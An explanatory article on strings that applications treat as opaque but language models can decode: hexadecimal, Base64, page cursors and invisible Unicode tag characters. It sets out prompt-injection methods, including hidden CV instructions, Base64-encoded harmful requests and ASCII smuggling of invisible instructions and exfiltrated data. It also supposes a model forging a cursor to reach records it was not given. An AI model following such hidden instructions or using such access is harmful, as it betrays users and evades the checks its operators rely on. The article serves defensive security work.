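# Encoded and opaque strings that language models can read and applications cannot

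## How one string can have two meanings

An opaque string is a value that an application stores, checks or forwards without interpreting its contents. Common examples are order numbers, session identifiers, web addresses, files encoded as text and customer comments. The surrounding code needs only the value's format and destination. Developers now also build language models into these applications to summarise mail, answer support tickets or operate other programs, and they pass the models the same values. A language model, which takes in text and generates a continuation, may recover content from a string that every other component passed along without interpreting, and may then act on it.

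The string `6d656574206174206e6f6f6e` has the same form as the record identifiers that the MongoDB database assigns by default, which are 24 hexadecimal digits, so an application can accept it, store it and look it up later. Each pair of digits also stands for one byte, and in ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters and punctuation, the twelve bytes spell "meet at noon". The application's parser, the code that decides by fixed rules what a string means to the application, treats the string as a valid identifier. The model's reading, the content a language model recovers from a string in its context, may be an appointment. It may also be nothing, because the reading can change with the model and the surrounding text, whereas the parser gives the same result every time.

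### What an application does with a string

Suppose a restaurant guide lets owners enter the name of their business. The guide can process the name without using its meaning. It validates the name by checking its length and characters against a rule, and rejects names that don't fit. It stores the name by copying the bytes into a database, which later returns them unchanged, and it forwards the name to a search index or a web page.

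Escaping a character means writing it in a form that another component's parser reads as plain text instead of syntax. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, explains this with a restaurant called Fred's Pizza. SQL, the language programs use to query databases, puts single quotes around a text value. An unescaped apostrophe in "Fred's" would therefore end the value early, and the database would read the remaining letters as part of the command. Angle brackets in web pages also need escaping, as do dollar signs and backticks in command shells.

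An escape works for only one parser. A name that is harmless in an SQL query can still break a web page, so a careful application escapes the value again for each destination. It can do this because each destination has a published grammar with a finite list of special characters. CERT.at asks whether anyone has formally defined quoting rules for language models, let alone standardised them.

### What a model does with the same string

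A model receives its input as one long text, not as separate fields. The application builds this text, the prompt, from the developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the task needs, such as an email, a web page or a database row. It usually follows a fixed format, called the chat template, that marks who sent each message. The computer stores the text as a sequence of bytes, which a program called the tokenizer splits into tokens, numbered units from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is often a single token, while a hexadecimal identifier is split into several, whose boundaries may not line up with its pairs of digits.

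The model then uses each token number to look up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, in a table. Its layers repeatedly combine each vector with those of the tokens before it, and the last layer produces the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

A model can recover "meet at noon" from the identifier because its training text contained encoded and plain forms side by side, and the resulting weights happen to produce the right continuation. Nothing in that arithmetic is a decoder for hexadecimal, or for Base64, the more common way of writing binary data as text. The application's developer has no setting that turns this ability off and no specification of when it works. In the usual design, the identifier also passes through the same layers as the developer's instructions. A database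 column has a type, and a row from it may have had an owner and an access rule, but the vectors don't include this information unless somebody adds it to the prompt as more text.

### Prompt injection and the missing parameter

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job description. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who mistook prompt injection for a familiar problem with a known fix.

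In the familiar SQL injection attack, an attacker puts a quote mark and some SQL into a form field. The usual defence is the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The application sends the database a query with a placeholder for the restaurant's name, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The name is sent separately and fills the placeholder after parsing, so neither an apostrophe nor any other input can change the query's structure. CERT.at prefers this to escaping because the user's text never enters the query.

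An equivalent for language models would need a point at which the model has finished interpreting instructions and only data remains. Language models have no such point because they compute each new token from everything before it. As David C puts it, there is only ever the next token, and current models do not enforce a separation between instructions and data inside a prompt.

Developers can try to separate the two by training a model to give priority to certain instructions, marking off external material with tags, or running a detector over it, and David C grants that such measures make injection harder. Researchers report these defences by attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model does what the injected text asks, whereas a parameterised query has no such rate. Cutting the rate from 40 per cent to 2, to take invented numbers, is useful, but an attacker can rephrase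 and retry rather than draw test cases at random. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection, though this is a judgement about how present models work and not a proof about all future ones.

He suggests thinking of the model instead as a "confused deputy", the established term for a privileged program that a less privileged party can induce to misuse its authority. CERT.at describes a human example, in which a chief executive forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this", meaning that the secretary should work out whether it was genuine. The secretary understood the email's wording but mistakenly treated it as instructions to follow, and carried them out.

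### A certificate with two names

The recruiter could in principle have found the hidden line in the CV by searching the document for it. If the candidate had encoded the line, the search would have turned up only a meaningless run of characters, but the model might still have decoded it. Security researchers call it a parser differential when two components derive different meanings from the same input. The idea is much older than language models, and a case from 2009 illustrates each part of it.

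A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement that ties a name to a cryptographic key. The site's owner generates the key and sends a request to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to vouch for names. The request may list a city and an organisation, but the authority validates only the Common Name, which holds the site's address. It usually does this by emailing the domain's registered contact to ask whether to go ahead. It then signs the certificate. When a visitor later connects, the browser compares the Common Name with the site's address. This system depends on the authority and the browser reading the same name from the same bytes.

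Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, showed several ways in which they might not. The simplest uses a NUL, the byte with the value zero. Certificates store a piece of text with its length in front, so any byte may occur in the middle, a NUL included. Programs in the C language traditionally store no length; they take a text to run until the first NUL. Now let an applicant who owns `other.example` request a certificate for this name:

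`bank.example` [NUL] `.other.example`

The name has 12 bytes before the NUL and 14 after it, or 27 including the NUL. An authority that reads all 27 bytes interprets the name from the right, as is normal for domain names, and treats it as an oddly named machine within `other.example`. It writes to the owner of `other.example`, who is the applicant and approves the request. The authority has followed its procedure, and it signs the certificate. The browser's certificate library stops reading the same field at the NUL and gets `bank.example`. The signature still verifies because nobody has altered the certificate. If the applicant can also divert a visitor's traffic, the browser will accept the applicant's server as the bank's.

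Kaminsky and colleagues found that the libraries behind both Firefox and Internet Explorer stopped reading the name at the NUL. In the Firefox library, an asterisk before the NUL was worse because it matched every site. The researchers inferred the certificate authority's part in the attack from the validation procedure. Cox (2009), in *CVE-2009-2408 firefox/nss*, an entry in Red Hat's bug tracker, noted that the attacker must first get the certificate signed. The command line of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography toolkit, printed the whole name with the NUL as an escape code, but OpenSSL's own function for fetching a Common Name stopped at the NUL. A Perl module dropped the NUL and joined the text on either side.

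Mozilla repaired the fault within weeks. *CVE-2009-2408* (2009), a copy of the official vulnerability record published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists Firefox before 3.0.13 as affected, along with older versions of Mozilla's mail program and of the shared library. The repair was possible because the certificate format gives the string's length, which was 27, so code that stopped at 12 was clearly wrong.

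Other differentials in the same work have no such cause. A certificate may contain several Common Names. Many programs built on OpenSSL took the first, Internet Explorer accepted any of them, and Firefox took the last. An authority that checks only the first name can therefore sign a certificate that Firefox accepts for a different site, even though the certificate contains no malformed bytes. Kaminsky and colleagues thought that accepting all the names was probably correct, but each policy makes sense on its own, and the danger comes from different programs using different policies.

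Eleven years earlier, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) had described the problem in more general terms in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*. They studied intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signs of attack. Such a monitor has to predict how the destination will handle each packet, and it can err in two ways. A monitor searching for the word "noon" will miss it if it accepts a stray packet containing an X that the destination rejects, because it then assembles "noXon". Ptacek and Newsham call this insertion. In what they call evasion, the monitor rejects a packet that the destination accepts, so it may assemble "non" and miss the word. Making the monitor stricter prevents insertion but allows more evasion. They tried their attacks on four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack.

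Some of these errors were bugs, such as a failure to verify a checksum. Others were what Ptacek and Newsham call ambiguities, which cannot be resolved by examining the packet alone. When two fragments of a message overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 kept the data that had arrived first, while Linux and several Unix systems could overwrite it with the newer data. Two machines in working order could therefore assemble different messages from the same fragments, and the monitor could not determine which message the recipient had assembled without information about its operating system.

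A filter that screens text before a language model is in the monitor's position, and the model is in the destination's. The filter's task is harder than the monitor's, though. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham could put the knowledge the monitor lacked into a table, with one line per operating system. There is no such table for how a model reads a string, because the reading depends on the surrounding text as well as on the model. No general method can prove that even two conventional parsers agree on every input, and a language model has no written grammar.

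### Recognising, decoding and acting

"The model understood the string" can mean three things, and the evidence on encoded strings becomes confusing when a test doesn't distinguish between them. A model recognises a string when its output treats the string as structured, for instance by identifying `6d656574206174206e6f6f6e` as hexadecimal. It decodes the string when it recovers the content, in this case "meet at noon". A small error can produce "meet at moon", because the codes for "n" and "m" differ by a single digit. The model acts on the string when the content changes what it does next, for example when an assistant with access to a calendar enters an appointment.

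None of these steps guarantees the next. A model can identify an encoding but decode the contents incorrectly, or decode a sentence correctly but only report it instead of following it as an instruction. A model can also act on the decoded text without writing it out, so a check that searches the output for the plain sentence can miss a case in which the model has already changed the calendar.

The distinction between decoding an instruction and acting on it matters most when a test result is reassuring. If a model acts on encoded instructions in almost none of the test cases, it may be decoding them and declining, or it may be unable to decode them. In the second case, it is safe only because it lacks a skill that the next model may well have. Testers cannot distinguish the two cases if they record only the final action.

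*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, scores decoding separately from what follows it. It covers 41 patterns of risky behaviour, using text-only sessions held in August and September 2025 with commercial models of that time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In several settings, the configurations that were better at reconstructing a disguised intent also produced more output that carried it out, at least where no safeguard intervened at that stage. Schwarz also reports counterexamples, and the models are more than a year old. The models had no tools, and Schwarz treated all their output as inert text, so the scores show a model writing what was asked for, not sending a message or changing a record. The resulting advice, to treat decoded content as untrusted until it has been classified afresh, is sound despite these limits, because any check the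 encoded form passed was on a different text.

### What counts as a security boundary

Whether a surprising reading is a vulnerability depends on what the system's owner has committed to prevent. In the cases that follow, a security boundary is a separation between parties with different levels of trust that the system's owner commits to enforce. The first half of this definition follows Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, which describes a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of parts of a system with different levels of trust. Its standard example is the separation between the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the ordinary programs that run on top of it.

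The second half comes from how Microsoft uses the word. When somebody reports a flaw, the company asks whether it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance for the supported versions. Otherwise, by default, it considers the flaw for a later release. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018), a draft that circulated in June 2018 put the first question more bluntly, asking whether the flaw violates a "promise" that Microsoft has committed to defending. The commitment has limits, since Microsoft acts "where commercially reasonable" and reserves the right to make exceptions. Outsiders can still hold the company to it, because each of the ten boundaries on the list has a goal that somebody can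 test, such as preventing one user from accessing or tampering with another user's data without authorisation.

Under the criteria, a component is a security boundary only if Microsoft has named it as one. A long list of other protections counts only as defence in depth, meaning that they make an attack harder but have known limits by design. A way around one of these does not by itself qualify for a security update. One example is the consent prompt that Windows shows an administrator before a risky change, which millions of people probably take for a barrier. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* states that a method of bypassing this prompt is not a security vulnerability, because the prompt is not a security boundary.

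By that standard, putting tags around an email in a prompt and training a model to be less likely to obey the text between them are both defence in depth. Both are worth having, but neither guarantees that the sender of an email can't make the assistant open another customer's record. To guarantee that, a developer has to write code that decides which records the assistant may open, regardless of how the model reads the email.

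## Base64 text in a data field

Base64 encodes any sequence of bytes using 64 characters that nearly every system passes on unchanged: the uppercase and lowercase letters, the ten digits and two symbols, usually the plus sign and the slash. Programmers use it to send data through channels built for text. Mail programs send photographs this way, web pages embed small images in it, and many sites use it for the string that identifies a logged-in visitor. How well a language model can read a Base64 value depends partly on how the encoding converts bytes to characters.

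### Three bytes, four characters

A byte is eight bits and can take 256 values, many of which have no printable character. Six bits can take only 64 values, one for each character of the Base64 alphabet. The encoder therefore takes three bytes at a time, lays their 24 bits end to end and cuts the row into four groups of six. The text "Hi!" is exactly three bytes long:

```
H         i         !
01001000  01101001  00100001

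010010  000110  100100  100001
18      6       36      33
S       G       k       h
```

The capital letters A to Z stand for the values 0 to 25, the small letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, and the two symbols for 62 and 63. Decoding uses the same table in reverse. If the last group has fewer than three bytes, the encoder fills in the missing bits with zeros and adds one or two equals signs, so "Hi" alone becomes `SGk=`.

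In hexadecimal every character keeps its own pair of digits, and "n" is `6e` wherever it stands. A Base64 character can straddle two letters. The G in `SGkh` holds the last two bits of "H" and the first four of "i". The spelling of a word therefore depends on where the word starts:

| Text | Base64 | Characters that carry "noon" |
|---|---|---|
| at noon | `YXQgbm9vbg==` | `bm9vbg` |
| for noon | `Zm9yIG5vb24=` | `G5vb24` |
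| from noon | `ZnJvbSBub29u` | `Bub29u` |

The word "noon" starts after three characters in the first row, four in the second and five in the third, counting the space. In "until noon" it starts after six, so it is encoded as in the first row, because the alignment repeats every three bytes. A program that searches encoded text for one word therefore has to look for three patterns, and inserting one letter at the start of a message changes the encoding of everything after it.

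A conventional decoder handles this by counting off characters in fours. A model receives tokens instead of characters, and a tokenizer merges runs of characters that are common in ordinary text, wherever they fall in a group of four. One token may cover a group and a half, and the next may begin in the middle of an encoded letter. Spelling isn't visible in the token numbers, so to decode a string exactly, a model has to have learned which characters each token stands for and keep track of how far into a group each token begins. Learning how "noon" is encoded at one offset doesn't directly help at the other two.

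### What a one-layer model picked up

Models learn to read Base64 despite this because it helps them predict the next token of internet text, the task they are trained on. That text contains plenty of Base64, in source code, configuration files and emails. A model predicts better if it learns that a run of Base64 usually continues as Base64, and better still if it learns regularities in what people encode. For example, source code is full of indentation, and six spaces are encoded as `ICAgICAg`. Where a tutorial prints a sentence next to its encoded form, whichever comes first is an excellent clue to the other.

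Researchers at Anthropic found traces of the first two steps in a very small model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart a language model with a single layer, whose main processing block had 512 neurons. Single neurons were hard to interpret, since one neuron might respond to academic citations, English dialogue and Korean text alike. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the neurons' joint activity *x* at each token as a sum:

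*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the space of neuron activity, and each *f* is the strength of that direction at the current token. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few directions are active at once. The researchers call each direction a feature, and they choose how many the autoencoder may use.

One feature responded to Base64 when there were 512 features, and three did when there were 4,096. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, a split that Bricken and colleagues traced to the tokenizer. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is a sign that no digit comes next. They saw no obvious rule for the third feature until they noticed how strongly it reacted to `ICAgICAg`. They then ran the strongest examples for all three features through an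 ordinary Base64 decoder, and only the third feature's examples contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text.

This small model responded differently to encoded text than to other encoded data, without being instructed to. It recognized encoded text, but nothing in the work suggests that it could decode a sentence. The features made further Base64 tokens more probable in its output. The result is three years old and the model was tiny even then, but the finding is useful because the model was so small. If one layer is enough to recognize encoded text, developers should assume that any current model can recognize it too.

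### Likely and unlikely sentences

Recovering the content is harder, and models tend to make more mistakes when the decoded text is unlikely English. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a simpler code called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so "noon" becomes "abba". They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences that an older model had rated as likely, middling or unlikely English. The encoded forms were about equally improbable in all three groups. A decoder that applied the rule would do equally well on each group, but GPT-4 got 51 per cent of the likely sentences right and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones.

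In a second test, McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar-looking word that left the sentence grammatical but odd, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both models produced the more likely wording of such sentences more often than the correct one.

The researchers explain this with a piece of probability theory. The chance that a given sentence is the right decoding is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

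P(sentence | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | sentence) × P(sentence)

For a program that applies the rule, the first factor is 1 for the right sentence and 0 for every other, so the second factor, how common the sentence is in general, has no effect. If a model has learned the code only roughly, many sentences seem to fit the cipher text about equally well, and the output depends mostly on the second factor. Less familiar codes should therefore produce output closer to stock phrases, and they did. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 turned a sentence about something not having been planned from the beginning into a warning about the apocalypse. With a shift of 10, it sometimes returned well-known sayings, and once the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

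GPT-4 made another kind of error when it decoded text with a shift of 2: words about ciphers appeared in its answers. For example, a sentence about a decision and the political climate came out as one about a "decryption" and a programming language. The request had mentioned a cipher, and the wording of the instructions altered the decoded text, which should have depended only on the data. Prompt injection is the reverse problem, in which text in the data alters the instructions the model follows.

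These models are long out of date. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, which was trained to work through problems at length, found much better results in many of the tests but the same qualitative patterns. A fluent decoded sentence is still weak evidence of a correct decoding, because models also produce fluent text when their decoding fails.

### How accurately models decode on request

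*Base64Bench*, a short project published in October 2025, measured Base64 directly. Its data set has 1,700 texts: 34 types, such as common words, web addresses, error messages, shell commands and access keys, with 50 randomly generated examples of each. Each model had to encode every text and to decode every text, 3,400 tasks in all. It could use no tools and was to output only the answer, with no written reasoning first. (GPT-5 ran on its lowest reasoning setting, since the interface offers no way to turn reasoning off entirely.)

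When only perfect answers counted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.9 per cent on encoding and decoding combined, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.7 and GPT-5 scored 65.8. Many of the failures were near misses, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6 when an answer needed only 95 per cent similarity to the target. Most models decoded better than they encoded, partly because the scoring gave no credit for an encoded answer that was not valid Base64.

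The hardest texts were random characters, which a model cannot guess from context. On random strings of about 130 characters, roughly the length of a common type of session token, Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58 per cent and encoded 42 per cent. It was the only model to decode any strings of about 800 random characters or more. Models with around 8 billion parameters were close to useless on the benchmark as a whole. All the ranked models are more than a year old. Several stronger models are missing because they refused the task or set off their providers' safety filters too often, so the figures probably understate what the best models could do even then.

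A more recent measurement comes from research on hidden messages. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, wanted to know whether models that missed a well-hidden message could at least decode one that stood openly in the text. They gave three models 87 texts that contained a literal Base64 string and 56 that contained a literal hexadecimal one. The models, all from the smaller and cheaper end of their makers' ranges, recovered nearly everything:

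| Model | Base64, of 87 | Hexadecimal, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 87 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 55 |

The conditions were much easier than in *Base64Bench*. The messages were phrases of one to four words and at most 20 characters. The prompt told the model that a message was present and which encoding it used, and the model could reason before it answered. Tailor and colleagues also compared only the letters, ignoring case. The two results therefore can't be read as a trend. The October 2026 figures do show that a cheap current model has no trouble decoding a short English phrase in Base64 when it has a reason to.

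*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small models that people can run on their own machines, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on 300 harmful requests in plain and disguised forms. One disguise was a Base64 string with an instruction to decode and follow it. The models often reported a successful decoding and then answered a request that nobody had made. Mistral 7B responded to one encoded request with a recipe for tomato sauce, to another with directions for folding a paper aeroplane, and to a third with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. McCoy and colleagues proposed a theory in 2023 that predicts much the same behaviour, in which a model that gets no usable information from the cipher text falls back on something familiar.

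An automated judge classed 984 of the 1,500 responses to encoded requests, or 65.6 per cent, as failures to understand. Maddula warns that this share may be too high, because the judge chose that label more readily than a human annotator did. The study also had no harmless requests for comparison. Even so, it shows that a count of harmful answers alone would have overstated the effect of safety training. The five models complied with a harmful request 343 times in plain text, but in none of those cases when the same request was in Base64. The judge classed 299 of those 343 Base64 responses as failures to understand.

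Other tests also found that small models couldn't decode Base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped Llama 3.1 8B from a Base64 test because it couldn't decode the strings. *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) tested the base models behind two guard models, which are classifiers that judge text before or after the main model handles it. The base models recovered none of the Base64 text that the researchers asked them to write out.

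### Memorised pieces or a learned rule

A model might decode Base64 by recalling common pieces it has memorised, such as the encoded forms of "Hello World" or of the opening of a typical configuration file. It could then read only content that is common on the internet. If it has instead learned a procedure that works on any string, it could read anything an application encodes in Base64.

There is good evidence for memorisation, particularly in small models. In Base64Bench, small models could handle some common words but failed on random text. Results on ciphers are similar. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested several models on Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4o, the only one with much success, did far better with a shift of 3, the usual textbook example, than with larger shifts, although someone who had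 grasped the rule would find a shift of 6 no harder. With a shift of 3, it also did far better on English words than on nonsense.

The random strings in *Base64Bench* are the best evidence that models do more than recall familiar phrases, because a model can't have seen a particular string of 130 random characters before. Each string takes up 44 groups of four Base64 characters, and a perfect answer needs every group to be right. If errors struck each group independently, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate of 58 per cent on whole strings would imply that it got about 98.8 per cent of the groups right. Recall can't produce that accuracy. *Base64Bench* cautiously concludes that the larger models use a method that is at least partly algorithmic.

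A model may combine memorisation with a general procedure. Each group of four characters decodes on its own, so a model could do well by memorising many short fragments and reliably finding where each group starts. For an application, this would count as a procedure because it would work on strings the model had never met, though it would still favour common fragments over rare ones. Research on a related code suggests that ordinary language is also involved. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) found that the intermediate layers of a model fine-tuned to write its reasoning in rot-13 still represented English. No published work appears to have traced how a large model decodes Base64 internally.

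When every character matters, it is sensible to decode the text with a program. An analyst who needs an address from a malicious script can't use one that is 95 per cent similar. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models analyse such scripts, gives some of its models decoding tools and the instruction that "guessed decodings are not acceptable".

### Instructions that pass a format check

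Suppose a delivery company's form has a reference code field that accepts any valid Base64. The application's parser checks that every character belongs to the Base64 alphabet, that the length is a multiple of four, and that equals signs appear only at the end. The string `bWVldCBhdCBub29u`, which encodes "meet at noon", passes. An attacker's page of instructions to an assistant would also pass, because the parser checks only that the string can be decoded, not what the decoded bytes contain.

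A string can be valid Base64 even if nobody encoded anything. The plain word `noon` is valid because it has four letters from the Base64 alphabet, and it decodes to three bytes that aren't text. The identifier `6d656574206174206e6f6f6e` is also valid Base64. A hexadecimal parser decodes it to twelve bytes, "meet at noon", while a Base64 parser decodes it to eighteen bytes of nonsense. A model may arrive at either reading or neither.

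Models' decoding errors give little protection against encoded instructions. Models are best at decoding ordinary sentences made of common words, and an instruction is usually a sentence of this kind. A reader can still understand "meet at noom", but an access key with one wrong character is useless. Exact-match scores therefore understate how much of an instruction a model recovers. Small models' failures do protect them, but only until the developer installs a better model.

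An application can use a filter to decode the field first. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) does this when enough of a text's characters belong to the Base64 alphabet. Schwarz proposes enforceable "decode-only" frames, in which a system may recover the hidden text but not yet act on it. Banning Base64 from prompts would be awkward because some fields need it and some developers encode untrusted text to distinguish it from their own instructions.

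### Session tokens and page cursors

The same ability also lets a model read data that an application itself put into a string. A session token is a value that a site gives a visitor's browser after login and that the browser sends back with each request (it is unrelated to a language model's tokens). Some session tokens are random numbers that point to a record on the server, while others contain the record itself. A common format for tokens that contain the record is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which usually has three Base64 parts separated by dots. The first two hold JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the third holds a signature. The signature lets the server detect changes to the data but doesn't hide it.

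JSON objects encoded in Base64 are easy to spot because they usually start with `eyJ`, a prefix that appears many times in a model's training data. A JSON object normally begins with a brace, a quotation mark and the first letter of a name. The brace and the quotation mark determine the first two Base64 characters, `e` and `y`, and the first four of the six bits in the third. The other two bits come from the letter, and since every unaccented English letter in ASCII starts with the bits 01, the third character is always `J`.

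Page cursors often have a similar form. When a service returns a long list in portions, it adds a cursor, a string that the caller sends back to get the next portion. The documentation may well describe the cursor as opaque. Here is one that a service might return:

`eyJhZnRlciI6NDF9`

It decodes to `{"after":41}`, so the next portion starts after item 41. An assistant that pages through the list for a user has this string in its context. The number 41 is harmless, but the service could have included an account number, a customer's email address or the internal name of a database. The developer may have assumed that nobody would look. Once the string is in a prompt, the model can read it about as easily as plain text, and can repeat its contents in a summary or an answer to somebody who was never meant to see them.

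A model that can encode Base64 may also write its own cursor. To request the items after number 90, it only has to change the last four characters, giving `eyJhZnRlciI6OTB9`. If the service treats possession of a cursor as proof that the caller may see that part of the list, a model can gain access by guessing a plausible cursor. The service can prevent this by signing cursors or by checking the caller's rights on every request. Neither measure keeps the contents private, so a service that needs privacy has to encrypt them or, more simply, keep them on the server and send out a random number. A random session token has no contents to decode, but it is still a credential, and a model can leak it by copying it.

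Base64 gives no privacy because anyone can reverse it with the published table, whereas reversing encryption requires a secret key. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) tested a range of models on nine ciphers and codes. The better models read Morse code and simple Caesar ciphers well, but none recovered the text from AES or RSA, the two modern encryption methods tested. The RSA key was so small that a person with a pocket calculator could break it, so that failure reflects the models' skill rather than the strength of real RSA. The models also failed on Bacon's cipher, which spells each letter as a group of five A's and B's and is no more secret than Morse. An unusual encoding may therefore defeat this year's models, but a developer who relies on one has no assurance that later models won't be able to read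 it.

### Decoding that nobody requested

The accuracy figures all come from models that were asked to decode. Base64 in a data field usually reaches the model as part of a record supplied for some other purpose, and no instruction mentions it. The figures don't show whether a model that can decode on request also does so in that situation. *Base64Bench* raises this question about monitors, models that watch over other models' work, but doesn't answer it.

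The closest research, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), had a different aim. It tested instructions hidden in material that an AI agent retrieves with its search tool, both in plain wording and in many altered forms. The plain version was among the most successful, at a little over 12 per cent, and success fell as the alterations grew heavier. Base64 did poorly, though it had worked well in earlier research, and the paper suggests that even models with 8 billion parameters reliably detect it. But the tests of small models show that models of that size mostly can't decode Base64 when told to, so many of them may instead have been unable to read the instruction.

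The one-layer model shows that a model can recognize Base64 without being asked, and the results from October 2026 show that cheap models can decode it when asked. This evidence does not measure how often they decode it unasked. A direct test would put a sentence into an unrelated field, in plain text for half the trials and in Base64 for the rest, and then ask a question that only the sentence answers, without mentioning the field.

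## Invisible Unicode characters in text and email

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, also includes characters that most programs don't display. Applications store and forward them with the surrounding text. A person who opens a record can see a Base64 string but not these characters, while a language model may receive them along with the visible words and read them as a message.

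### A hidden copy of ASCII

Each Unicode character has a number, called its code point, which is written in hexadecimal after U+. Capital A is U+0041. The 128 code points from U+E0000 to U+E007F make up the tag block, and most of them are copies of the ASCII characters in the same order, so tag A is U+E0041. Adding hexadecimal E0000 to each code point of "meet at noon" produces twelve tag characters, and subtracting it restores the text.

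The block was originally meant to label the language of a passage. A program could put a language tag and the tag letters "fr" before a French quotation, and software that didn't support tags would show only the quotation. Unicode later discouraged this use and repurposed the characters for flag emoji. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains how these flags are encoded. Most national flags consist of two special letters, such as U and S for the United States. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales instead start with a plain black flag, followed by a region code in tag letters (`gbeng` for England, `gbwls` for Wales) and a tag character that ends the sequence.

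Tag letters without a flag in front of them normally display as nothing. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offers a harmless test file. In a browser, the file shows a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A script that prints the name of every code point lists twelve more characters, which spell "Language Log". Whether the characters are invisible depends on the program that displays them. Several readers, most of them on Windows, saw a row of accented letters and symbols because their software had guessed the wrong character encoding.

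### The first demonstrations

Riley Goodside, a security researcher, discovered that language models could read these characters and posted a demonstration on Twitter on 11 January 2024. He pasted text containing invisible instructions into ChatGPT, and the instructions made it create a picture with OpenAI's DALL-E. Cisco, the network equipment company, notes that another user soon found the same weakness in Grok, the chatbot built into Twitter.

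Days later Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, published a program that converts text into tag characters and back. The blog post *ASCII Smuggler Tool* describes the program and lists places where text could be hidden for a model to read, such as web pages, PDF files and databases. It also points out that applications are vulnerable if they rely on a person to check what a model receives or does, because the person may copy, forward or approve text without seeing all of it. Models can also write tag characters, which gives an attacker a way to get data out of an application.

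A few weeks later, Rehberger named the method "ASCII smuggling" in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, and this is now the usual term. He later used tag characters in an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024, according to press coverage that Language Log collected.

### A possible explanation in the bytes

Computers usually store Unicode text as UTF-8, which takes one byte for an ASCII character and two to four bytes for any other. Tag letters take four:

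```
A        U+0041     41
tag A    U+E0041    F3 A0 81 81
tag B    U+E0042    F3 A0 81 82
tag a    U+E0061    F3 A0 81 A1
```

The first three bytes are the same for every letter. The last is the letter's ASCII byte plus hexadecimal 40 (64 in decimal). Spaces and digits have hexadecimal 80 as their third byte and add a different number to the ASCII byte.

This regularity could matter because of how tokenizers handle rare characters. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) divides current tokenizers into two kinds. Byte-level tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, build every token out of bytes, while byte-fallback tokenizers, such as Gemma's, use bytes only for characters that have no token of their own. Either kind can turn a tag letter into a short run of tokens for its bytes. The developer gets no warning. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) points out that a tokenizer with byte fallback never reports an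 unknown character, so the usual check for text it can't handle always returns zero.

A model gets some practice reading such runs in training. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that rare Chinese characters and emoji were among the main sources of fallback bytes. To read tag letters, the model could learn to ignore the constant bytes and apply one substitution to the last byte. It wouldn't need to see many hidden messages to learn this substitution or adapt it from a similar task.

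Two experiments from 2025 are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In *À la recherche du sens perdu*, Erziev (2025) wrote the instruction to say "abracadabra" in characters from obscure parts of Unicode and tested up to 4,342 encodings per model. Each encoding stored the ASCII character in the last eight free bits of the UTF-8 bytes, as the tag block does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet understood 301 of them with no other instruction. In a smaller test of the same model, Erziev moved the ASCII bits to the front, and the success rate was 0.9 per cent.

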